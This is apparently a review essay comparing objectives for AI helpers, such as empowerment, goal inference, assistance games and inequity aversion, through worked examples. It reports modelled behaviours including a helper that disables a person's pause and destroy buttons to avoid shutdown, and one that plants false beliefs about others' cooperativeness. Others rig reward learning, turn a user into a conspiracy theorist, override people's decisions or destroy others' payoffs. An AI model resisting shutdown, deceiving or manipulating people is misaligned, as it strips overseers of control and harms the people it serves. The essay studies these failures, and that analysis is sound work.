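### A measure for people who make mistakes

Capacity also overstates how much control a person has if she often chooses badly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of individual power that allows for such mistakes, as part of a larger objective that combines the power of many people. The helper doesn't try to infer the person's actual goal. It uses a model of how she would behave if she had each possible goal g, and calculates the probability C_g that she would attain it, with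 a discount for delay. Her power is

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where the sum covers all the goals. They derive this formula from a set of axioms. According to one of these, power depends on how attainable the goals are but not on which goals they are. Another requires that a choice between two certain outcomes give more power than a choice between two coin tosses, which implies that ζ is greater than 1. They suggest a value of 2.

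If the woman in the example could always take whichever door she wanted, every C_g would be 1 and her power would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Her preference for one door does not affect her power, so the helper gains nothing by unsettling that preference. If she took the door she wanted only 90% of the time, her power would be log₂ (4 × 0.9²) ≈ 1.70 bits. If she took a random door regardless of what she wanted, it would be log₂ (4 × 0.25²) = −2 bits. The capacity would be 2 bits in all three cases.

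More options can therefore reduce a person's power. Suppose she picks the option she wants from a menu of k with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), so that mistakes become more common as the menu grows. Heitzig and Potham show that her power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). If β and ζ are both 2, her power peaks at 1.09 bits with six options, and she gets what she wants about 60% of the time. With 20 options, her power would fall to 0.65 bits, although the capacity would rise from 2.58 to 4.32 bits.

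A helper that maximised capacity would overwhelm her with options. It could do this without changing what she wants or how well she chooses, so the failure would remain under a no-shaping test that held both fixed. The result of the exact-measure test depends on what the designer meant to measure, because capacity accurately measures what her actions could bring about, but not what she can bring about on purpose.

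Heitzig and Potham's measure creates another incentive to influence the person. If β is 3 instead of 2, the best menu grows to about 19 options and her power increases. They note that if β varies with the situation, the helper has an incentive to seek situations where people are more rational. This could be welcome, for example if the helper encouraged her to sleep before an important decision.

They expect a helper with this objective to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will act. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one model, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and slightly prefers quick results, the helper asks once before it acts.

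Heitzig and Potham also predict that the helper might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain. For example, if people will cooperate only when they expect others to, it might exaggerate how cooperative everyone is. This deception would stop if the helper could not change people's beliefs, but would continue if it measured their power exactly, because the false beliefs do increase their power. That supports the shared-cause view if the deception counts as a failure. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that it does, since the helper would deceive people only when this increased their power overall. To discourage it, they suggest penalising the helper when people's beliefs about how others behave differ from its own model of that behaviour.

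The helper may also resist being switched off. In another of their models, it can enable or disable two buttons, one that lets a person pause it and one that lets her destroy it. Her power over the rest of her affairs is y bits while the helper is active and x bits otherwise. The helper usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would reduce her power permanently, but leaves the pause button enabled. When x and y are large, however, it does better to disable both than to leave only the pause button enabled if

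pγ(y − x) > 1,

where p is the probability that she pauses it whenever she can, and γ, which is just below 1, is the weight it gives to the future. In a simulation with x = 90 and y = 100, the helper left the pause button enabled only if p was below about 1 in 11. The more she depends on the helper, the stronger its incentive to prevent her from pausing it.

In this case, the no-shaping test can hold her access to the buttons constant while leaving the helper free to assist her in other ways. The failure would then disappear, because the helper could no longer disable the buttons. It would remain under the exact-measure test, because the model already assumes that the helper knows her power exactly. This also supports the shared-cause view.

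A person might come to depend on the helper and lose the ability to do things without it, yet her measured power would stay high as long as the helper kept working. This would not happen if the helper's actions could not erode her abilities, and it would be less likely if the measure properly accounted for the chance that the helper might fail. Heitzig and Potham propose making the helper assume that it could stop working at any time, or even begin to reduce people's power.

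### When the harm falls on someone else

Yang and colleagues measured harm to bystanders by comparing a bystander's effective empowerment under a trained assistant with that under one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts of a five-by-five grid for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained by goal inference |
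|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to empower the user without getting in the bystander's way.

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stayed on top of the goal for the rest of the run. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. An assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander, so leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment even though the trained assistant did not cause the trap.

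None of this required controlling what the user wanted, since the user followed a fixed planning rule that the assistant could not change. Measuring the user's empowerment exactly would not have protected the bystander. If the shared-cause view covers only failures to help the intended person, it does not explain the harm to the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the two people's empowerment together. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Because the joint objective counts the bystander's empowerment, the assistant can raise its score by shaping the bystander too.

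## Does inferring someone's goals reward changing those goals?

A helper that is scored against a person's fixed goal, and treats her behaviour only as evidence about that goal, gains nothing by changing what she wants. If it is scored against whatever she wants at the time, or last said she wanted, it can gain by steering her towards a goal that is easier to meet. Goal inference can also fail while her goals stay the same, because many different goals fit the same behaviour.

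### Inverse planning

A woman walking down the street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use this example in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to explain how people read one another's intentions. Inverse planning means inferring a person's goal from the actions they planned to achieve it.

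This requires a model of how people choose. Baker and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability that someone with goal g takes action a is

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(a)),

where Q_g(a) is how good the action is for that goal and β measures how reliably she chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal once the observer has seen the action:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) P(g),

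where P(g) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

Suppose a person stands between a library five steps to her left and a café five steps to her right. The observer considers the two destinations equally likely, each remaining step subtracts 1 from a move's value, and β is 1. A step left leaves four steps to the library and a step right leaves six, so someone going to the library steps left with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.88. One step left therefore raises the observer's probability that she is going to the library from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. If β were 0.25, the same two steps would raise it only to 73%.

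In experiments with animated mazes, this method closely predicted the goals people attributed to moving figures. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses the same two rules to infer what agents believe as well as what they want. But Baker and colleagues describe inferring goals as an ill-posed problem, because a few actions aren't enough to determine what someone wants without strong prior assumptions about her possible goals.

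Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, put another agent's goal into a reward. Their social agent receives

ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (the cost of its own action).

The agent helps if ρ is positive and hinders if ρ is negative. A larger positive ρ makes it care more about the other agent relative to its own costs. The demon Māra would be a hinderer in this model, and would score badly under a reward with a positive ρ, at least if Māra could not change what the others wanted.

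Twenty adults watched clips of a large figure and a small one in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. In one clip, the large figure clears a boulder from the small one's path, then pushes it onto the flower and lets it rest there. The model's predictions about the large figure's goals correlated with people's judgments at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a model based on visual cues such as distance. The large figure could control where the small one went but not what it wanted, and pushing it onto the flower helped when it wanted the flower.

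### Assistance games

The assistance game is the most developed way to reward a helper for serving a goal it has to infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. That reward depends on the state of the world, their actions and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human observes θ. It is drawn once, at the start, and the players' actions can change the state of the world but not θ.

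In one of their examples, a human makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that the human's is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot that expected people to act this way would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 more paperclips, for a total reward of 92 × 0.52 ≈ 47.8. She does better by making one of each, provided the robot takes this as a sign that she values them about equally. It then makes 50 of each, for a total reward of 51. The shared reward alone makes it worthwhile for the human to teach and for the robot to learn.

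The assistance game is the best reply to the shared-cause view as it applies to inferred goals. Talking the human into a different goal cannot raise the robot's reward, because the reward depends on θ, which doesn't change. The robot also can't expect its questions to shift its beliefs toward the easier goal. If it gives the library a probability of 50% and correctly models how people answer questions, its estimate after any question will still average 50%. A question can still make the robot more certain, which helps it serve the human.

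An assistant that shares the human's goal can also be rewarded for revealing its failures. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that tries to install software for an experiment and succeeds half the time. Logging is off, so the human can't see whether the installation worked. Running the experiment is worth 1 if it did and −2 if it didn't. Not running it is worth 0. Running it without a log would average −0.5, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, which raises the average from 0 to 0.5. The best policy therefore reveals the assistant's errors. The paper contrasts this with training on human ratings, which can reward a system for hiding error messages.

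The reply holds only if the helper can't control θ, and recent work has largely kept that assumption. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended assistance games from about ten possible goals to about 10⁴⁰⁰, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a robot and a human who take turns acting. Both still draw the goal at the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change between rounds, but not in response to earlier rounds.

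In a simulation, the designer can choose θ and score the helper on it directly. Nobody can read a real person's θ, so the score has to come from something the person says or does, which the helper may be able to influence.

### Rigging what the helper learns

A learning process that looks like inference may let the learner choose its conclusion. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child treats the first answer as final. Being a banker then brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor brings 1, because the banker's reward is easier to obtain.

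Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents are likely to say.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" if it asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
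| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the right reward and the learner can only discover them. It is *unriggable* if no policy changes the reward function the learner adopts on average. For example, a child might learn which career to pursue by asking one of its parents. If the parents always agree, the answer already exists and either parent will reveal it. If they answer independently, they sometimes disagree, and then the right career depends on which parent the child asks. If the child knows they will disagree, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

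A child who can rig the answer may accept a loss to do so. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because that brings 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking the father brings 1. But whichever career is right, asking her leaves the child 1 worse off than asking him. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under unriggable learning never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards makes the best policy accept such a loss.

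They also trained agents in a small grid world with the same rewards and a penalty of 0.1 per move. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent walked to the mother before collecting the banker's money. It scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided them. Without an answer, it counted each career as half right, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by its own calculation. It scored −0.1 by the doctor's reward, which either parent would have confirmed, when it could have scored 0.9. A helper trained this way might avoid asking a person what she wants if it expected her answer to lower its score.

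An unriggable learning process can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns reward if its side loses. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a helper might get someone to want whichever of two things was available that day, without changing how often she wanted each.

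Nobody in the career example changes the parents' opinions. The child would therefore still choose badly under a no-shaping test, which fixes those opinions, but not under the exact-measure test, which would score the child on whichever career was actually right. This counts against the shared-cause view. The better explanation is that the learning rule uses an answer without accounting for how the child obtained it. A helper could exploit the same rule by asking a woman only when she is tired whether she still wants to learn the piano.

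In other cases, rigging does involve shaping. If a helper closes the corridor to the library, the person in the earlier example will walk towards the café. An observer that ignores the closed corridor will conclude that she wants coffee, although her goal has not changed. Proper inverse planning would account for the closed corridor, so her steps would provide no evidence about her goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses the same dependence on behaviour for a harmless purpose, designing animations so that viewers infer that one character is helping another.

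Riggable learning may be hard to avoid in practice. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and designers usually want users to be able to correct an assistant. Their proposed remedy relies on the answer people would have given without the agent's influence.

### When the goals themselves can change

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that the goal is fixed. In their model, each action can change both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. The designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge each step.

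One option is to score each step by what the person wants at that moment. A helper would have this objective if it kept a perfectly accurate, up-to-date estimate of her goals and earned reward for satisfying them. Carroll and colleagues show what could happen with an AI system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates the idea and rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, then H exposures in a row score

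−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

The total is negative for one exposure, zero for two and positive for three or more. A system that looks more than two steps ahead therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him that way.

They prove a more general result for a finite world in which a person has two possible cognitive states and a particular action moves her permanently from the first to the second. Suppose the highest achievable long-run average reward after the change, as judged by the changed person, exceeds the highest achievable without it, as judged by the original person. Then a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change her, even if doing so lowers the reward at first. If the change lowers the total reward by C once and then raises it by g per step, the net gain over H steps is gH − C, which is positive once H exceeds C/g. In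 Bob's case, g is 100 and C is 200, since the first exposure earns −100 instead of +100.

The theorem doesn't show that a short horizon is safe. Clickbait gets attention immediately but makes people trust later recommendations less, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead may recommend it when one that looks further ahead would not. Some forms of influence take several steps, and a system with a short horizon cannot discover them in training.

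The two tests give the same results for the conspiracy example as for the woman whom the helper persuaded to want B, so this example also supports the shared-cause view. Better inverse planning would make the problem worse in one respect, because the helper gains from creating Bob's new enthusiasm only if it notices that enthusiasm.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believed them, the system would keep showing them to him, and if he later lost interest by chance, it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Measuring his preferences from time to time might not help, because by then he would say he wanted to stay as he was.

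Serving someone's initial goals can change those goals. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy and he is doing nothing about it. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then dislikes the life and rates each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved. His dislike would not have arisen if his wants had stayed fixed, so this failure disappears under the no-shaping test, though it remains under the exact-measure test. Yet the assistant gains nothing from the change in his wants, which is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted. The case therefore fits the shared-cause view only if that view covers harmful influence as well as influence that the score rewards. Carroll and colleagues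 compare eight objectives and find that each risks unwanted influence or excessive caution.

A helper may also start to influence people because its model of them is more realistic. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) considers robots that plan with a model of how people learn. The robot's objective is to complete a task with little assistance. This objective does not mention influence, but the paper predicts that the robot will change people's preferences to achieve it. In one simulation, a person might come to prefer placing an object on a different tray, and a robot that assumed she could not change her mind put too little effort into influencing her. Planning with the assumption that goals are fixed can thus reduce influence even when the assumption is false. Training on a score that real people produce would not offer the same protection, because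 the helper could find by trial and error that changing people raised its score.

### Goals that behaviour cannot identify

A helper could watch someone forever, without affecting her, and still be unable to tell what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the helper knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe her with a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy is π = p(R). The helper knows π and has to infer R.

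They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward function R and always produces the behaviour π. Everything a person does is therefore compatible with every goal. In the library and café example, someone who wants to go to the library and has β = 1 steps left with probability 0.88. So does someone who wants to go to the café and has β = −1, which means that she tends to choose the worse action. Watching more steps would never distinguish the two, and observers favour the library only because they assume that people tend to act in their own interests.

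One might hope to rule out strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that some of the simplest explanations are useless:

- She wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- In every situation, she wants to do exactly what she does.
- She wants to avoid everything she does and always chooses the worst option.

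A realistic account of her wants and biases is likely to be much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Preferring simpler accounts doesn't even distinguish a realistic goal from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better than his. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confident manner that he has the winning hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but calling makes sense for both.

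A helper that chose the wrong goal could do great harm, and only the exact-measure test would remove that harm. This is strong evidence for the proxy-specific view. Goal inference may still be possible, because people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a helper would need such assumptions built in.

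### Systematic mistakes

Inverse planning usually gets these assumptions from the noisy-choice rule, which treats mistakes as random. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses this rule but notes that it accounts only for non-systematic departures from the best choice. Many human mistakes are systematic, such as procrastinating, forgetting, and giving too much weight to the present.

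Suppose a woman wants to finish an essay but has a habit of checking her phone. The helper assumes that she would check it in 20% of idle moments if she wanted to work and in 80% if she wanted to relax. In fact, she checks it in 80% of idle moments either way. Each check multiplies the helper's odds that she wants to relax by four, so five in a row multiply them by 1,024. The checks are not evidence of what she wants, and watching her for longer tends to make the helper more confident in its mistake.

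People may also be unsure of their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies someone who learns what she likes by trying things, and points out that robots commonly assume people like what they choose. Someone who keeps using one desk arrangement might never have tried a better one. If a robot set up her usual arrangement every morning, she might never find out that she would prefer another.

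Misreading the phone habit also supports the proxy-specific view, because the helper can make that mistake without influencing the woman. The goal-inferring helper's failure in Du and colleagues' grid supports it as well, because it occurred when the true goal was missing from the helper's candidates.

### Influence that pays even when the goal is fixed

Assistance games protect a person's wants but not her beliefs. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that shares a person's goal may still do best by limiting what she sees, and they identify three reasons for this.

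An assistant may change what a person sees in order to pass on information. If she is choosing a software version and only the assistant knows which versions will work, it can hide the others. It doesn't need to do this if it can tell her which ones work. The assistant may also want to learn her preferences. When she chooses between two similar computers, it can make one look like a different type, see which she picks, and use the answer when it schedules a later job. This incentive disappears if the two can communicate freely.

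The remaining reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She would learn which is better and by how much from a full manual, but only which is better from a summary, so with the summary she would expect the better setting to be worth 4, the average. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks the better setting with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is the value she expects from it.

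| What she reads | Chance that she chooses correctly | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, averaged over both cases | 86.5% | 3.86 |

The assistant raises its score slightly by giving her the summary. It has shaped her beliefs to do so, but she also benefits, judged by her own goal. Emmons and colleagues also show that if she knows the assistant's policy, her beliefs can stay well calibrated even though she has less information.

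A stronger form of influence is to take over her decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a helper that can override a person's behaviour and make her pursue a goal of its choosing. Uncertainty about what she really wants can make this worthwhile. In a hypothetical example, she would achieve 0.80 by her original goal if left alone, while an override would achieve 0.79 by that goal and 1 by the new one. If the helper thinks there is a 10% chance that the new goal, once imposed, is what she truly wants, the expected score from overriding her is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.79 ≈ 0.81, which is higher than 0.80. The helper would leave her alone if it knew that only her original goal counted, or if it could not override her, so this failure disappears under both tests.

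Even a helper that knows her goal can gain by changing her if she pursues that goal badly. If her mistakes left her with 0.60 and the helper could make her pursue the same goal perfectly and achieve 0.80, it would gain by doing so. This incentive remains under the exact-measure test and disappears only if the helper cannot control her behaviour. It therefore supports the shared-cause view if losing control of her own decisions harms her. The score cannot be used to determine whether it does, because Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

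## Does penalising unequal outcomes reward control over others' outcomes?

An inequity-averse helper can gain by destroying part of what a better-off agent has. This is control over the other agent's state, as the shared-cause view predicts. But the incentive comes from how the objective combines the two payoffs, and other objectives that favour equality do not create it. If the penalty for being ahead is strong enough, a helper that is ahead can also gain by wasting its own payoff, which involves no control over anyone else.

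### Envy and guilt in one formula

The usual formula comes from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), which sought to explain why people share in some experiments and act selfishly in others. In the ultimatum game, for example, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both of them with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but people often refuse low offers, and proposers hardly ever offer less than 20%.

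For two players with payoffs x_i and x_j, player i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0).

The weight α sets the penalty for being behind (envy), and β sets the penalty for being ahead (guilt). Only one penalty applies at a time when there are two players. With more players, each penalty is an average over the others, and player i ignores any inequality among them.

Suppose a responder with α = 0.5 is offered 2 out of 10. Accepting scores 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 and refusing scores 0, so the responder refuses, which leaves both players with less money.

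Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. They exclude a β of 1 or more because a person with that β would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead over someone else, which they find very implausible. They see no reason to set an upper limit on α.

### An example with two agents

In the table, one helper is behind the other agent and has α = 0.5. A different helper is ahead and has β = 0.6.

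| Helper's action | Helper's payoff | Other agent's payoff | Helper's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind: do nothing | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Behind: pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's payoff | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ahead: do nothing | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Ahead: give 1 | 9 | 5 | 6.6 |
| Ahead: give 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ahead: burn 1 of its own payoff | 9 | 4 | 6 |

The helper that is behind doubles its score by leaving both agents worse off. As long as the other agent stays ahead, the helper raises its score by giving up 1 unit to destroy D of the other agent's units if D is greater than (1 + α)/α, which is 3 here. The helper would also turn down a chance to benefit the other agent without losing anything itself, because each unit that agent gained would lower the helper's score by 0.5. This is a serious defect in a proxy for care, since the person being helped may well have more than the helper.

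A helper that is ahead does best by sharing equally if β is above 0.5, because giving away 1 narrows the gap by 2. Burning 1 narrows the gap by only 1, so it raises the helper's score only if β is above 1. Even then, giving is better if it is possible. With β = 1.2, the helper would score 2.8 by doing nothing, 4 by burning 6, and 7 by giving 3.

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down can be justified only if equality matters above all else or if it has indirect benefits later. Neither condition holds in the example, where the payoffs are all that anyone receives.

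The helper would stop destroying the other agent's payoff under a no-shaping test that prevented it from lowering that payoff but still let it give. It would continue under the exact-measure test, because the payoffs in the table are already exact. Both results fit the shared-cause view. However, setting α to 0 would also stop the destruction, without reducing the helper's power over the other agent. The formula puts a negative weight on the other agent's payoff whenever that agent is ahead, which is enough to explain the failure.

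Burning is clearer evidence against the shared-cause view, because a helper with β above 1 and no way to give would burn its payoff even if it could not affect the other agent. An objective that rewards this is a poor proxy for care even though the other agent still has 4 and is not harmed, because the helper has destroyed resources for no benefit.

### Apples and fines

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to games that last many steps. Players in such games earn rewards at different times, so comparing rewards at a single step would say little about who is ahead. Each agent instead compares running totals that gradually fade:

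e_j(t) = γλ e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t),

where r_j(t) is agent j's reward at step t, and γλ is a number below 1 that sets how slowly old rewards fade. At every step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, calculated from these totals. Every agent can see everyone's total.

The experiments used groups of five agents in two games where each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer and stops apples from growing. An agent has to leave the apple field to clean it and gets no reward for doing so. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and an area that has lost all its apples never recovers. In both games, agents can fire a beam that subtracts 1 from their own reward and 50 from the target's. Ordinary reinforcement learners did badly in both games. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

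In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, meaning they were averse to being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned and the group collected many more apples. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others for taking too many apples, and the apples lasted longer.

The formula strongly rewards fining. With the same weights, an agent that has 0 scores −50 when compared with one other agent that has 10. If it fines the other agent, it has −1 and the other has −40, so its score rises to −1 − 0.05 × 39 = −2.95. The gap is now almost four times as large, but it lowers the score by only 1.95 because the weight on guilt is so small.

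Hughes and colleagues report that fines consumed a large amount of the group's reward in Harvest. Because the fines also protected the apples, they may qualify for the exception for indirect benefits. An agent gained by controlling what others received and how they behaved, and the group did better as a result. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, the improvement disappeared, which suggests that the penalties work as an early warning of losses that would otherwise come much later.

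A smaller experiment removed any such benefit. In the Take apples game, two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples can press a button that removes all the uneaten apples from the other room. Selfish agents did not press the button, but envious agents did, although they gained no apples and could not improve the other agent's behaviour. In two similar games, guilty agents used a button to give apples to the other agent, in one case to their own detriment. The same formula can therefore produce generosity or destruction, depending on which agent is ahead and what the buttons do.

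### When agents know exactly what others receive

More recent experiments suggest that accurate information about others' rewards does not prevent these failures. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) gave some inequity-averse agents the others' true rewards. Other agents had to estimate those rewards by learning to predict their own and applying what they learned to the behaviour they saw in others.

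In a five-agent version of Cleanup, agents that knew the true rewards stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. They have not tested this explanation directly.

The running totals probably contribute, because an apple keeps adding to an agent's penalty until its effect on the total fades. If the totals fade by 5% per step, an agent that stays ahead receives a total penalty of β × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 20β for each apple. If later penalties count as much as immediate ones, eating stops being worthwhile once β exceeds 0.05. Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1 on β therefore does not rule out waste in a long game.

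An agent that stops eating gives up its own payoff, much like the helper that burns what it has. It can do this without any control over the others, so the failure supports the proxy-specific view.

With a weaker penalty, the agents that knew the true rewards collected 964 apples per episode, and the poorest of them received about 96. The best inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates collected 1,353, and the poorest received about 252. These agents also used a forecast of what each agent would earn later, and they harvested about half as much without it, so poor information was not an advantage in itself. If an agent's true position includes the apples it can expect, a total of past rewards mismeasures it even when every reward is correct, so measurement may explain part of this failure. But the forecast was not a general remedy, because inequity-averse agents that used it and learned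 without memory harvested nothing when they could see only part of the map.

In a seven-agent version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards ended with an average group total of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Only the beam could make the total so negative, so the agents must have been firing at one another. But the 95% interval was ±4,576, which is too wide to establish that they did worse on average. Agents that were rewarded when they estimated that others were doing well averaged −1,604, with a similarly wide interval. Agents that know the true rewards can evidently still get into destructive fights, but inequity aversion may not be the only cause.

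Equal payoffs can also be the wrong target. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Harvest in which five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Agents could fire a beam that removed its target from the game for 25 steps. Under Hughes and colleagues' objective, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. This left the remaining apples to the high earners, so it did not narrow the gap.

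A related objective penalised agents when the ratio of their own reward to the others' average moved away from a target, in this case equality. Both types of agent then fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were targeting them to reduce the difference in rewards.

The gap in time spent out of the game disappeared when Demir and colleagues compared each agent's reward with its own range of past rewards and let agents share information only with those nearby, even though the agents still had the beam. This is good evidence that the comparison rule was responsible, although the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

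Guilt can also lower total payoffs by making agents cautious. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026), two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a gamble for both of them. A guilt penalty for gambles that left the partner short reduced the average difference between their returns from 2.55 to 1.55, but their total return fell from 22.7 to 18.4. The penalty itself may account for part of that fall, and each result comes from a single training run. Mehta and Shah based the size of the penalty on human data, but their estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

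### Language models that pay to punish

Language models sometimes reduce inequality by making the better-off person worse off, even without training on an inequity penalty. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) had models watch one player divide $30 with another. The model could accept the division and keep its $10, or pay part of it to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player received nothing extra either way. Several models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, punished unfair divisions at roughly human rates. *Outraged AI* (2025) used a similar task, in which punishing the divider took 0 to 9 of the model's 10 points.

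These models were probably trained on a great deal of text about people punishing unfairness, so their choices do not show what they would learn from an inequity penalty. Punishment can also discourage future unfairness, and a model might take this into account even in a task where punishment has no such effect.

In ultimatum games, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated an α (envy) of about 0.454 and a β (guilt) of about 0.542 for Google's model Gemma. People usually show more envy than guilt. If the estimates are right, Gemma would share when ahead and would not burn its own payoff, but when behind it would pay 1 unit to destroy more than about 3.2 units of the other player's payoff. The estimate of α is doubtful because it implies that Gemma would refuse offers below about 24% of the money, yet Gemma accepted any positive offer.

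Developers can also train such preferences into a model deliberately. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes models on a utility function that includes self-interest, a form of Kantian morality and the envy penalty. The penalty puts the same negative weight on another agent's payoff when that agent is ahead.

### Favouring equality without levelling down

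An objective can favour equality and still rise whenever anyone becomes better off. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a function of this kind. For positive payoffs it is

u = (Σ w_j r_j^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where r_j is agent j's payoff, w_j is the weight on it, and ρ controls the concern for equality. If ρ is 1, the result is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values give more importance to those who have less.

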